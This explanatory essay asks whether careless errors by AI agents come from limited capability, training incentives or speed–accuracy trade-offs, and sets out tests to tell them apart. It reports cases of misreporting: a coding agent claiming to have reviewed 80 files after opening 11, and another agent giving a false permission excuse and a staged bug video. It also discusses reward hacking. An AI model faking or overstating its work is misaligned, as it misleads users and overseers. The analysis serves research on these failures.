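# Why language models make careless errors: limited capability, training incentives and speed–accuracy trade-offs

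## What a careless error is, and the three explanations

Companies now sell large language models as agents that open files, run commands and work through long jobs unsupervised. These agents often make mistakes on things they can get right. A model may drop a condition that it applied correctly a minute earlier, or hand over a result as finished without checking it. Users call this careless or lazy, which describes how the work looks but not what caused it. There are three competing explanations. The model may not be reliable enough for the job, which is a capability limit. Its training may have rewarded careless work or failed to penalise it, which is a training incentive. Or the errors may result from making answers faster or cheaper, which is a speed–accuracy trade-off.

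The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a case of this to *Fortune* magazine, and Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reported it that July. A user gave 80 files to Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, and told it to go through each one, flag the issues and fix what it could. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report to back this up. It had opened 11. (The story passed from the user to Russell to a reporter, and the article includes no log of the session, so it can't carry much weight as evidence. It is still a good specimen.)

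Small, independent lapses don't explain why this agent missed 69 of the 80 files. An agent that opens each file with probability 0.99, independently of the others, opens all 80 only about 45% of the time, but it misses fewer than one file on average. A single failure that ends the run can explain a gap this large. If, after each file, there is a 5% chance that the agent loses its place and treats the job as finished, it reaches the eightieth file less than 2% of the time. So a capability limit can explain the case, provided the agent's weakness is in keeping track of the list and not in reading the files.

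Training could also explain it. If graders during training read the model's final report but never checked which files the model had opened, a false report about 80 files would have scored as well as a true one and taken less work.

The speed–accuracy trade-off might explain why the agent opened only eleven files, since opening the other 69 would have taken time and money. It doesn't explain why the agent claimed to have opened all 80, because an agent that sampled eleven files to save time could have reported that.

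### A test for carelessness

A careless error is an error on something that the same model gets right under nearby conditions, such as another attempt, more thinking time or a request to check. In Russell's case, the test would be to give the agent one of the skipped files by itself. If it opens the file and finds the bugs, the skip was careless. This definition leaves out effort and attitude because nobody can measure them in a program. "Nearby" is a matter of degree, but a hint that gives away half the answer changes the task.

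To see what the test is for, suppose a model is asked for the fuel cost of running a pump from noon on 1 February 2100 to noon on 1 March 2100. The pump burns 3 litres a day, and fuel costs £2 a litre. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so February 2100 has 28 days, the pump burns 84 litres, and the fuel costs £168. The model answers £174, the cost for 29 days.

A model that answers £174 when the correct figure is £168 may do so for any of four reasons. It may know only the rule that every fourth year is a leap year. This is a gap in knowledge, so the model will answer £174 again tomorrow and will tell anyone who asks that 2100 is a leap year. It may instead know the calendar but misread the question, counting both 1 February and 1 March as full days and getting 29 days instead of 28. Clearer wording would fix that, but more thought about leap years wouldn't.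 It may also be lying, if its working arrives at £168 but it answers £174 because the user mentioned that he had already promised his boss that figure. Finally, it may be able to state the century rule on request and get £168 in seven attempts out of ten, but in this attempt have applied the four-year rule and moved on. Only this last error is careless, though all four produce the same answer.

Researchers make some of these distinctions in schoolchildren by interviewing them. For *Newman Error Analysis*, Ellerton and Clements (1996) had 206 pupils in Malaysia and Australia answer 24 mathematics questions, then talked with them about their errors. Their scheme separates comprehension failures from careless errors, and the mix of errors differed strikingly between questions. The rough equivalent for a model is to have it restate the question before it answers.

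Carelessness is harder to distinguish from lying, because a model that lies may also get the task right on a second attempt. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu recounts how OpenAI's coding agent Codex attributed a software bug to the wrong change to the code. When he asked for a video of the bug in the real test environment, the agent replied that it lacked permission and instead gave him a video from an artificial browser environment that made a fake reproduction of the bug look real. When he asked again later, it made the video he wanted. Judged by the retest alone, the claim about permission would pass for a careless error. But carelessness doesn't explain the staged video, because faking a reproduction takes extra work. We therefore have to check what the agent did as well as retest it, and that check is missing for the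 80 files. The agent's report was careless if it was written from the instructions without consulting a count, but it was a lie if the agent's working contained the number eleven.

### Slips, mistakes and half-learned skills

Psychologists have studied a version of this problem for decades, and a little of what they found applies to language models. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) distinguishes mistakes, which are errors in forming an intention, from slips, which are errors in carrying it out. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason gives medical examples in which both kinds of error put a wrong dose on the chart. A physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who leaves a kidney patient's dose unadjusted, because he doesn't know that it needs adjusting, has made a mistake.

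Reason also explains that omissions are the most common errors because a person can lose a step when making the plan, holding it in memory or doing the work, and can then miss the gap when checking. Each of these stages is a place to look in an agent's log. People, too, can report undone work as done without lying. Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) describes people who think about doing something, don't do it, and later believe they did.

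The analogy with human slips has limits. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that people's errors cluster at the edge of their knowledge, where they have some awareness of what they don't know, whereas a model can make errors almost anywhere and states them as confidently as its correct answers. They wrote in January 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. Still, nothing in the research on human error justifies concluding that a model's error has the same cause as an absent-minded slip just because it looks like one.

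The retest does carry over, because it assumes nothing about mechanism. As Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, recount, the education researchers Newman and Clements gave students the same items on several occasions, and counted an error as careless if the student solved that item on another occasion. Tutoring software does something similar with probabilities. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common model of student learning, a student either knows a skill or doesn't. The slip parameter *S* is the chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill, and the guess parameter *G* is the chance of a right answer from one who doesn't. Say the software starts out 90% sure that a student knows the skill, with *S* = 0.1 and *G* = 0.2. After a wrong answer, the probability that the student knew it all along is

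(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53,

which is close to a coin toss. If the student then gets the next two questions on that skill right, the figure rises to about 0.96 (leaving aside anything learned in between), and the error now looks like a slip.

Zhang and colleagues compared a detector of this kind with one based on behaviour, such as the time a student spends on a question, after allowing for what the student probably knows. They tested both on 181 middle-school students playing a game about decimals. The detectors did not agree on which errors were careless. Students with more careless errors by the first measure tended to score higher on a later test, while those with more by the second tended to score lower. This suggests that work that looks hurried is different from work the student could have got right, which is a reason for some suspicion when a user calls an agent's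 output lazy.

Edutopia's *Can We Stop Calling Them Careless Mistakes?* (2021), an essay by a fifth-grade mathematics teacher, argues that apparent carelessness is often incomplete mastery. A student who can fill in the blank in ⅔ × __ = 1 and can work out that 2² − 3 is 1 may still fail at ⅔ × __ = 2² − 3. The student has the skill, but not firmly enough to use it when something else also demands attention.

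The slip parameter is most vulnerable to this objection because it assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. A model that answers correctly seven times in ten may "know" the answer and slip the other three times, or it may have only part of the skill, and its score would be the same in both cases. An error therefore counts as careless if the model passes the retest, but passing doesn't show what caused the error. The explanation has to come from how people train and run the model.

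### Training, thinking and sampling

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge. It also teaches the model to continue text plausibly, and "I have reviewed all the files" is a very plausible continuation of a request to review all the files, whether or not the model has reviewed them.

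The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests, another model, or a person. Schneier and Sanders note that the version of RL that helped make ChatGPT a success rewarded responses that human evaluators approved of. The training program uses only the score, so it can't discourage a fault that the grader can't detect.

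Many current models write text for their own use, called thinking tokens, before they answer or act. Like all tokens, these take time and money to generate, so developers provide a setting, usually called reasoning effort, that controls how much of this text the model writes. The user may choose the setting or may not know it exists.

Models also pick their tokens partly at random, so two attempts at the same question can differ. Researchers use this variation to distinguish what a model can do at all from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 70% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 99.8%.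 A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that many of the model's errors count as careless under the retest, but it doesn't show why the model makes them.

### The explanations at full strength

The best argument for a capability limit starts with the claim that occasional success doesn't show mastery. A darts player who hits the treble twenty on a third of throws isn't being careless on the rest. On this view, reliability is part of the skill, perhaps the last part to develop, and long jobs expose unreliability because they offer more chances to fail. This explanation doesn't require training to have rewarded carelessness, or the model to have traded accuracy for speed. It also covers the false report, since a model that loses track of which files it has opened will also lose track when it writes the summary.

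Advocates of the training-incentive explanation can accept all of that and still point to the scoring. Suppose an honest report of partial work scores 0.3, while a false report of complete work scores 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it. The false report then scores higher on average if the grader catches it less than 70% of the time. Over many attempts, RL reinforces whichever report scores higher. Getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend is called reward hacking. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Nolan that the apparent laziness of recent models is a form of it, in which they take the easiest path despite the rules they were given. Children learn similar habits. The Edutopia essay describes a draft textbook problem in which a farmer packs 5 bags of 12 apples, and the question then asks how many *oranges* he has. Nearly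 the whole class answered 60, because they had learned what answer is expected in such problems and ignored the type of fruit.

This explanation is strong because it accounts for both the false report and the skipped files. However, outsiders seldom see the graders a company uses, so it is easy to explain almost any error this way after the fact.

Of the three explanations, the speed–accuracy trade-off has been studied the longest. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the standard account, in which a person or animal facing a choice gathers evidence bit by bit and responds once the evidence reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives faster answers and more errors, with no change in ability. The mathematics comes partly from Abraham Wald's work on problems such as inspecting a batch of goods for defects, where checking each extra item takes time or money and a sensible inspector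 stops as soon as the risk of error is acceptable. By the same reasoning, some careless errors may be worth accepting for the effort they save. Opening 11 files out of 80, for example, might be a reasonable inspection plan if the user had wanted an estimate.

Heitz also warns that an average score at a single threshold mixes up strategy with task difficulty, and that experimenters should control the threshold to separate them. The closest equivalent for a language model is controlling reasoning effort, and researchers do much of their testing of the three explanations by varying it.

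*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, a paper on measuring response times, points out that every decision process strikes some balance between speed and accuracy, whether or not anyone chose it. The trade-off is therefore not always deliberate, though people often describe it that way. In language models, the balance could be set in at least three ways. The model might set it during a job, by ending its checks sooner where an error would matter less. Training might have set it earlier, so that the model now stops short out of something like habit, whatever is at stake. Or the developer might choose it through a setting. This last kind certainly happens. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning from high to medium in March 2026 to reduce delays, and reversed the change in April after users disliked it, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding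 #8*. That trade was deliberate, though Anthropic's aim was speed and the extra errors were a side effect.

The explanations overlap most at the length penalty, which reduces the training reward for each token or for tokens beyond a limit. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough. Longer answers cost more, he said, so developers then pushed the other way, sometimes so far that models did less than users had asked.

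Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. A check that takes 1,000 tokens then lowers the reward by 0.1. If it would raise the model's accuracy from 90% to 96%, it adds only 0.06 on average, so training teaches the model to skip it. In general, a check raises the reward only if the accuracy it adds is greater than the penalty per token times the number of tokens it uses. An error that the check would have caught results from a training incentive, because the reward favoured unchecked work. It also results from a speed–accuracy trade-off, because the developer gave up some correct answers for shorter ones, perhaps without calculating that the loss was six in a hundred. Both explanations apply, so there is little point in asking which one "really" caused the error.

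In other cases, training incentives and speed–accuracy trade-offs operate separately. A developer who turns down a finished model's reasoning effort trades accuracy for speed without changing the training incentives. A grader that can't distinguish 11 files from 80 rewards the false report even when using more tokens carries no penalty.

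## What each explanation predicts and how to test it

The agent that opened 11 files and reported on 80 fits all three explanations at least in part, so more cases like it would do little to distinguish between them. A useful test changes something that should affect careless errors under one explanation but not the others.

### Small slips in long jobs

Suppose a model slips on each step of a job with probability *e*, independently of the other steps. It then finishes a job of *n* steps without a slip with probability

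(1 − *e*)^*n*.

A model with a per-step error rate *e* of 1% completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a model with an error rate of 0.1%. A user who sees only the long jobs may well attribute the first model's failures to a lack of effort.

If such slips explain all the errors, longer jobs should fail more often, at a rate predictable from the single-step error rate, and a second run should produce errors at different steps. Slips should also be equally common whether or not a step will be inspected. Inspection is the most useful thing to vary, because the training-incentive explanation predicts more errors in steps that nobody will inspect.

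The shape of the curve is less useful, because slips are seldom independent. If half of all jobs are easy and produce no slips, while the other half have a slip rate of 2%, the average is still 1%, but 57% of hundred-step jobs finish without a slip instead of 37%. A model that notices and repairs four out of five slips lowers its effective rate from 1% to 0.2% and finishes 82% of those jobs without an uncorrected slip. A model whose slip rate rises as its notes accumulate will do worse than its early steps suggest. How well the results fit the formula is therefore only weak evidence for or against a capability limit. Even a good fit could come from a model that had learned to cut corners on one step in a hundred, at random.

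### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") and −*w* for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability *q* earns *q* − *w*(1 − *q*) on average if it answers. This beats the zero for abstaining when

*q* > *w* / (1 + *w*).

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess is worth making. With *w* = 1, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure, and with *w* = 10 only if it is more than about 91% sure. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering when *w* = 1, and loses 1.2 when *w* = 10.

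Most well-known tests of language models set *w* to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give this as the main reason why models still hallucinate, which means that they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. *Nature* published a revised version of their argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. (Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.)

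The argument starts with pretraining, and with a generous assumption: the training text contains no errors at all. A model that learns to imitate this text will still produce some. To prove it, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging one. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones of the kind found in the training text and half random errors. Use the model as a judge by looking up the probability it gives each statement, and count a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

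(rate of errors in the model's output) ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cutoff. Calibration here means that the model gives the statements above the cutoff about as much probability in total as they have in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

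The formula follows from the two ways a model can misclassify a statement. If it classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a fair amount of probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it classifies a valid statement as an error, it gives that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability goes to other statements below the cutoff, nearly all of which are false.

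Birthdays are the clearest case. A stranger's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that wasn't trained on the date can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. If a fifth of a collector's butterflies are the only ones of their species in the collection, the next butterfly has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

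The estimate doesn't cover every error. Models have often invented references to books and papers, even though such references usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models representing such facts poorly, which is a different failing from having seen too few examples. Both are capability limits, and nothing so far requires a training incentive to explain it.

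The incentive arises after pretraining. Later training stages could in principle teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored discourages this. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may well get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

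In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but subtracting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This check reduced GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who went by accuracy would have dropped it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same check raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

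Kalai and colleagues want test designers to print the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and abstain when errors are expensive. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has it right.)

The weakest step in this argument is the one from tests to training, because a public test score is not a training reward. Kalai and colleagues answer that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by these scores, so the scores shape the model anyway. That is plausible, but they don't show this happening in any particular model. The link is much more direct where the training reward itself has *w* = 0. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, describe this as the usual reward in RL on problems with checkable answers, where a right answer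 earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) concludes that this kind of RL selects against declining to answer across everything the model trains on. It also says this reading would be refuted if a repair to the model's internal workings fixed three known failures of reasoning models at once without any form of abstention.

### What critics answer

Some critics think no change in scoring could be enough, because the errors are unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer a proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list all models and all questions, and let the true answer to question *i* differ from model *i*'s answer, so every model gets at least one question wrong. But the proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which hardly anyone disputes, and not that a model must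 state falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by describing a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its post about the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, saying that models can abstain when uncertain.

The drawback of this reply, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out, is that a system that abstains enough to be safe may have to sharply restrict the questions it answers. The database with a calculator never hallucinates, but it is too limited to be useful as an assistant. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) instead attributes the difficulty to a world that keeps producing cases unlike the ones a learner has met. It still allows that such errors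 can become rare where the range of tasks is narrow enough.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) raises a more troublesome objection for anyone who studies agents. It attributes many errors to a wrong internal picture of the world, and abstention doesn't help with these because the model has no reason to be unsure. If an agent's record of its own work wrongly shows 80 open files, the agent can be 99% confident in its report and will still answer even at *w* = 10.

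Wei Xing, an academic who wrote an essay published on ScienceAlert, accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that developers will act on it. He argues that users want confident answers, and that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes more computing than guessing. Better scoring would not remove the need for this extra computing. His objection adds the speed–accuracy trade-off to a dispute otherwise about capability and incentives.

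Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both capability and incentive as causes but don't separate them by experiment. That criticism is fair, and it limits what their work can contribute here. Most of their examples also aren't careless errors, since a model that has never seen a person's birthday won't get it right by trying again. Their argument about scoring still applies, because an agent that reports "I opened 11 of the 80 files" is admitting what it doesn't know, just as a model does when it answers "I don't know".

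### When checking pays

The guessing threshold treats the model's confidence as fixed, but an agent can often raise its confidence by doing more work. The illustration below extends the earlier length-penalty example to a grader that misses some errors. The illustration and its numbers are invented.

A piece of work contains a slip with probability *p*. If the model checks its work, it finds and repairs an existing slip with probability *d*. The grader notices a slip that is still there with probability *g*, and then gives 0 instead of 1. The check costs *c* in length penalty. Without a check, the average reward is 1 − *pg*. With one, it is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*)*g* − *c*. The check therefore raises the reward only if

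*p* · *d* · *g* > *c*.

Suppose a model makes slips in 10% of its work (*p* = 0.1), a check fixes 80% of them (*d* = 0.8), and checking lowers the reward by 0.03 (*c* = 0.03). If the grader notices every slip, the expected gain from checking is 0.08, which is more than *c*, so a reward-maximising model checks. If the grader notices one slip in five, the gain falls to 0.016 and the model skips the check. The user then receives errors in 10% of the work instead of 2%, though the model's ability hasn't changed.

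| Situation | *p* | *d* | *g* | *c* | *p·d·g* | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader notices every slip | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Grader notices one slip in five | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.016 | No |
| Same weak grader, cheaper check | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Perfect grader, model seldom slips | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.016 | No |
| Perfect grader, model seldom finds its slips | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | No |

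Capability affects *p* and *d*, incentives affect *g*, and the speed–accuracy trade-off affects *c*. Because *c* is a length penalty, it also belongs partly to training incentives. Any of these four values can lead a model to leave a result unchecked.

In the table, the model that seldom slips doesn't check and leaves errors in 2% of its work, the same share as the weaker model leaves when it checks. A developer can therefore make a model more capable and find that it checks less, so users see just as many errors.

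Harsher penalties can make up for a weak grader. If the grader deducts a further *w* points for each slip it detects, the condition becomes *p* · *d* · *g* · (1 + *w*) > *c*. For the grader that detects one slip in five, setting *w* = 1 raises the left side to 0.032, which makes checking just barely worthwhile again.

All this assumes that checking never spoils a right answer. If a check turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability *s*, the condition becomes *g* · [*p* · *d* − (1 − *p*) · *s*] > *c*. With a perfect grader, the left side drops from 0.08 to 0.035 when *s* = 0.05, and falls below zero when *s* = 0.1. A model that skips checks of that last kind isn't being careless, because they would make its work worse on average.

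The illustration also assumes that training finds the behaviour with the highest reward, which real training may not do. Once the model is in use, there is usually no reward to earn, so its behaviour is a habit from training and *g* refers to the graders used there. If the habit formed because those graders didn't inspect every line, a user who does inspect every line won't change it, unless training also taught the model to behave differently when someone is checking.

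### Eight tests and their confounds

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause and the tester keeps everything else the same. The last column gives the most likely reason for a misleading result.

| Test | Capability limit | Training incentive | Speed–accuracy trade-off | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | Errors move around between attempts, or recur where knowledge is missing | The same shortcut recurs | Errors stay about as common while the effort setting stays the same | A learned shortcut can also appear at random |
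| Allow more thinking | Errors fall only where thinking makes a step possible | Errors fall little if the model still stops early | Errors fall steadily | More thinking also adds ability |
| Ask afterwards whether the work was complete | The model often can't tell | The model reports the gap, because the question now asks for it | The model reports the gap and can list what it left out | Spotting an error is easier than avoiding it |
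| Vary how checkable the result is | No difference at equal difficulty | More errors where graders in training couldn't look | No difference at equal cost | Work that is hard to check is often harder to do |
| Vary the stated stakes | Errors remain, though the model may abstain more | The habit persists | Fewer errors at high stakes, if the model itself sets the balance | A warning also works as an instruction to think longer |
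| Change the training reward | Little change unless skill improves | Carelessness follows what the grader rewards | Carelessness follows the length penalty | Further training can also teach the skill |
| Compare stronger and weaker models | Stronger models make fewer careless errors | No improvement, or more errors where graders can't look | Errors follow the thinking budget | The models differ in training as well as strength |
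| Read internal activations | No sign of the gap when the model reports success | A sign of the gap alongside a report that omits it | A sign of the gap, perhaps with one of stopping early | A signal can be present without affecting what the model does |

Repeating a question is the easiest of these tests to run and the easiest to misinterpret. When asked repeatedly for a person's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time but never the right one, so the variation came from missing knowledge rather than carelessness. High error-incoherence, meaning that a large share of a model's error comes from variation between attempts, can likewise reflect missing knowledge.

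To test the effect of checkability, a tester needs pairs of equally hard tasks that differ in how easily a grader can check the results. Such pairs are difficult to find. For example, programs with automatic tests are easy to check, but an agent can also use the tests to find what to repair, so it would make fewer errors even without an incentive. A tester could instead keep the task identical and change only what the grader will see. An agent could review the same 80 files under two sets of instructions, one stating that the grader will compare its report with a log of opened files and the other that the grader will read only the report. A difference in errors between the two would be hard to attribute to the files. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the agent's habit may be too fixed for a sentence in the instructions to change.

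Naboulsi tried to hold capability constant in another way, with 900 questions that call for citations in law, science and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real but obscure works that a model is unlikely to have memorised, and a third have no suitable work to cite. To check that no such work existed for the last group, he searched the relevant databases for similar titles and rejected any question with a close match. A model can't correctly cite a work it never memorised or one that doesn't exist. Naboulsi therefore reasons that if inability is the only cause, the model should invent citations at similar rates in both cases, and that a difference would suggest another cause.

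The matching is careful, but equal rates don't rule out an incentive. A grader that never looks up citations rewards invented ones equally in both groups.

His other design changes only the prompt. The same model gets each question in three versions, one that asks for citations, one that doesn't, and a control that asks for an answer of similar length without citations. The control is needed because longer answers leave more room for errors of every kind. But Naboulsi accepts that a model that invents sources when asked for them may just be following instructions.

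Stated stakes are easier to vary precisely, because the guessing threshold determines the ideal response. Kalai and colleagues append scoring rules to the same questions with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. Mohamadi and colleagues state penalties from 1 to 100 and compare these with a version that mentions no penalty. A model that adjusts to the stakes should abstain more as the penalty rises, and also check its work more if it can. But users rarely state a threshold in ordinary requests, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to requests without one.

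The most direct test of a training incentive is to change the reward while keeping the starting model, tasks and amount of training the same. Mohamadi and colleagues do this by varying the penalty for wrong answers, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment of this type could prove that reward causes invented citations. Such an experiment can show that a certain reward produces careless work, but not that a company used such a reward for the model it sells. Outsiders can get a little closer to answering that second question with a stand-in grader. Naboulsi built one that scores answers using only the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited work exists, to find out which answers would score higher. This shows what a superficial grader would reward, though the company's real grader may be better.

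Comparisons between stronger and weaker models are hard to interpret because commercial models rarely differ in strength alone. Their developers may have used different graders and length penalties, and people give harder jobs to the model they trust more. Comparing successive stages of one model's training, as Naboulsi does, removes some of these differences. The main problem remains because a later stage can teach skills and bad habits together.

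Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it works. Researchers can train a probe, a small program, to predict some fact from these numbers, such as whether the work is complete. If a probe could read "11 of 80" from the activations while the agent was writing that it had opened every file, losing count would be a poor explanation for the false report. But the model might not use that number when writing the report, so a tester should also alter the signal and check whether the report changes. A probe that finds nothing provides even weaker evidence. Before running his experiments, Naboulsi decided to treat a failed probe as a sign that it had not transferred from the task it was trained on, not as evidence that the signal was absent.

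### Why more thinking and a second look prove little

People often run two of these tests informally, by raising the reasoning effort or asking the model whether it is sure. If the answer improves, they conclude that the model could have done the work but didn't bother.

Letter counting shows what is wrong with this conclusion for reasoning effort. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes thinking tokens, spelled out the word letter by letter and got 1. Models receive text as tokens, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, so the individual letters aren't directly available. Spelling out the word makes them available. R1 was not taking more care over something that V3 could already do, because the extra text made a difficult task into an easy one. (The two are different models, but Kalai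 and colleagues assume that their training data was similar.)

In the checking illustration, more thinking can lower *p* and raise *d*, and it also lowers the effective *c* if the tokens are free to use. Both a capability limit and a speed–accuracy trade-off therefore predict an improvement.

A better design takes steps that the model gets right individually at low effort and puts them into a long job. If the model then fails those steps at low effort but succeeds at high effort, it had the ability to do them, though it may have lacked the ability to keep track of them. To distinguish losing track from stopping early, a tester can supply a list of finished and unfinished steps at every turn. An agent that stops at step 11 of 80, with the remaining 69 listed and most of its token budget unused, hasn't lost track of the steps. An incentive or a trade-off would then be the likelier cause, and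 the tester could vary the length penalty in training to see how much it contributes to the problem.

Asking afterwards has a different weakness, which is that finding a fault in finished work is usually easier than avoiding it. An agent can find the fault in a false report on 80 files just by comparing it with the list of files it opened, but to produce a correct report it has to keep an accurate record through the whole job. The theorem about judging and writing supports this, since the rate of errors in a model's output is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges statements. However, that result concerns random errors, and a model's own errors are probably harder for it to spot.

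When an agent is asked "Did you open every file?" and promptly apologizes with an exact count, it may have known the count while writing its report, or it may have worked it out only when asked. One test is to give the log and the report to a fresh copy of the model that took no part in the job. If the copy finds the gap just as readily, the agent could have given its answer without remembering that it had skipped anything.

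The question also suggests that something may be wrong, and a model that has learned to agree with users may admit to errors it didn't make. A tester should therefore ask the same question equally often of an agent that did open all 80 files, and count how often it apologises too.

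## Experiments with repeated attempts, longer tasks and self-correction

The easiest way to test the three explanations is to change a model's task without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A tester can ask the same question thirty times, make an easy task longer, or plant an error in the conversation and see how the model responds. Such experiments are good at showing that a model makes errors on tasks it can do, but worse at showing why, because training is already over and the tester cannot change what it rewarded.

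### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A model that gives the same wrong answer on every attempt has a different fault from one that is wrong in a new way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting a model's error in two. Bias² is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

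error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

with both quantities first added up over all the questions.

Software tests give the simplest example. Suppose a coding agent attempts the same repair 30 times and passes a certain test in 21 of them. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7, bias² is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Bias² and variance add up to the failure rate, 0.30, so error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%. For a single test with pass rate *m*, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, because the variance *m*(1 − *m*) divided by the failure rate 1 − *m* is *m*.

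With more than one test, error-incoherence can rise even when an agent improves. An agent that passes one test in 90% of its runs and never passes a second has an error-incoherence of about 8%, because nearly all its errors come from the test it always fails. A better agent that always passes the second test and does no better on the first makes one eleventh as many errors, but its error-incoherence is 90%. A high value means that the remaining errors are erratic, though there may be very few of them.

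Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the multiple-choice questions they put ten different sets of worked examples in front of each question and took three answers with each set, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the preceding text as well as the luck of sampling. (Their main measure for these questions replaces squared differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The trends came out the same with squared differences.)

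On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions make models think longer, so this could be an effect of difficulty. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by whether they were above or below that question's median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. This is possible because accuracy doesn't depend on how errors are spread across questions. For example, an agent that passes each of two tests half the time is as accurate as one that always passes the first and always fails the second, but its error-incoherence is 50% rather than 0%.

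Larger models didn't reliably have lower error-incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, error fell with size on every group of MMLU questions. Error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest is noisy. Of the three model families tested this way on MMLU, only Meta's Llama 3 didn't follow this pattern.

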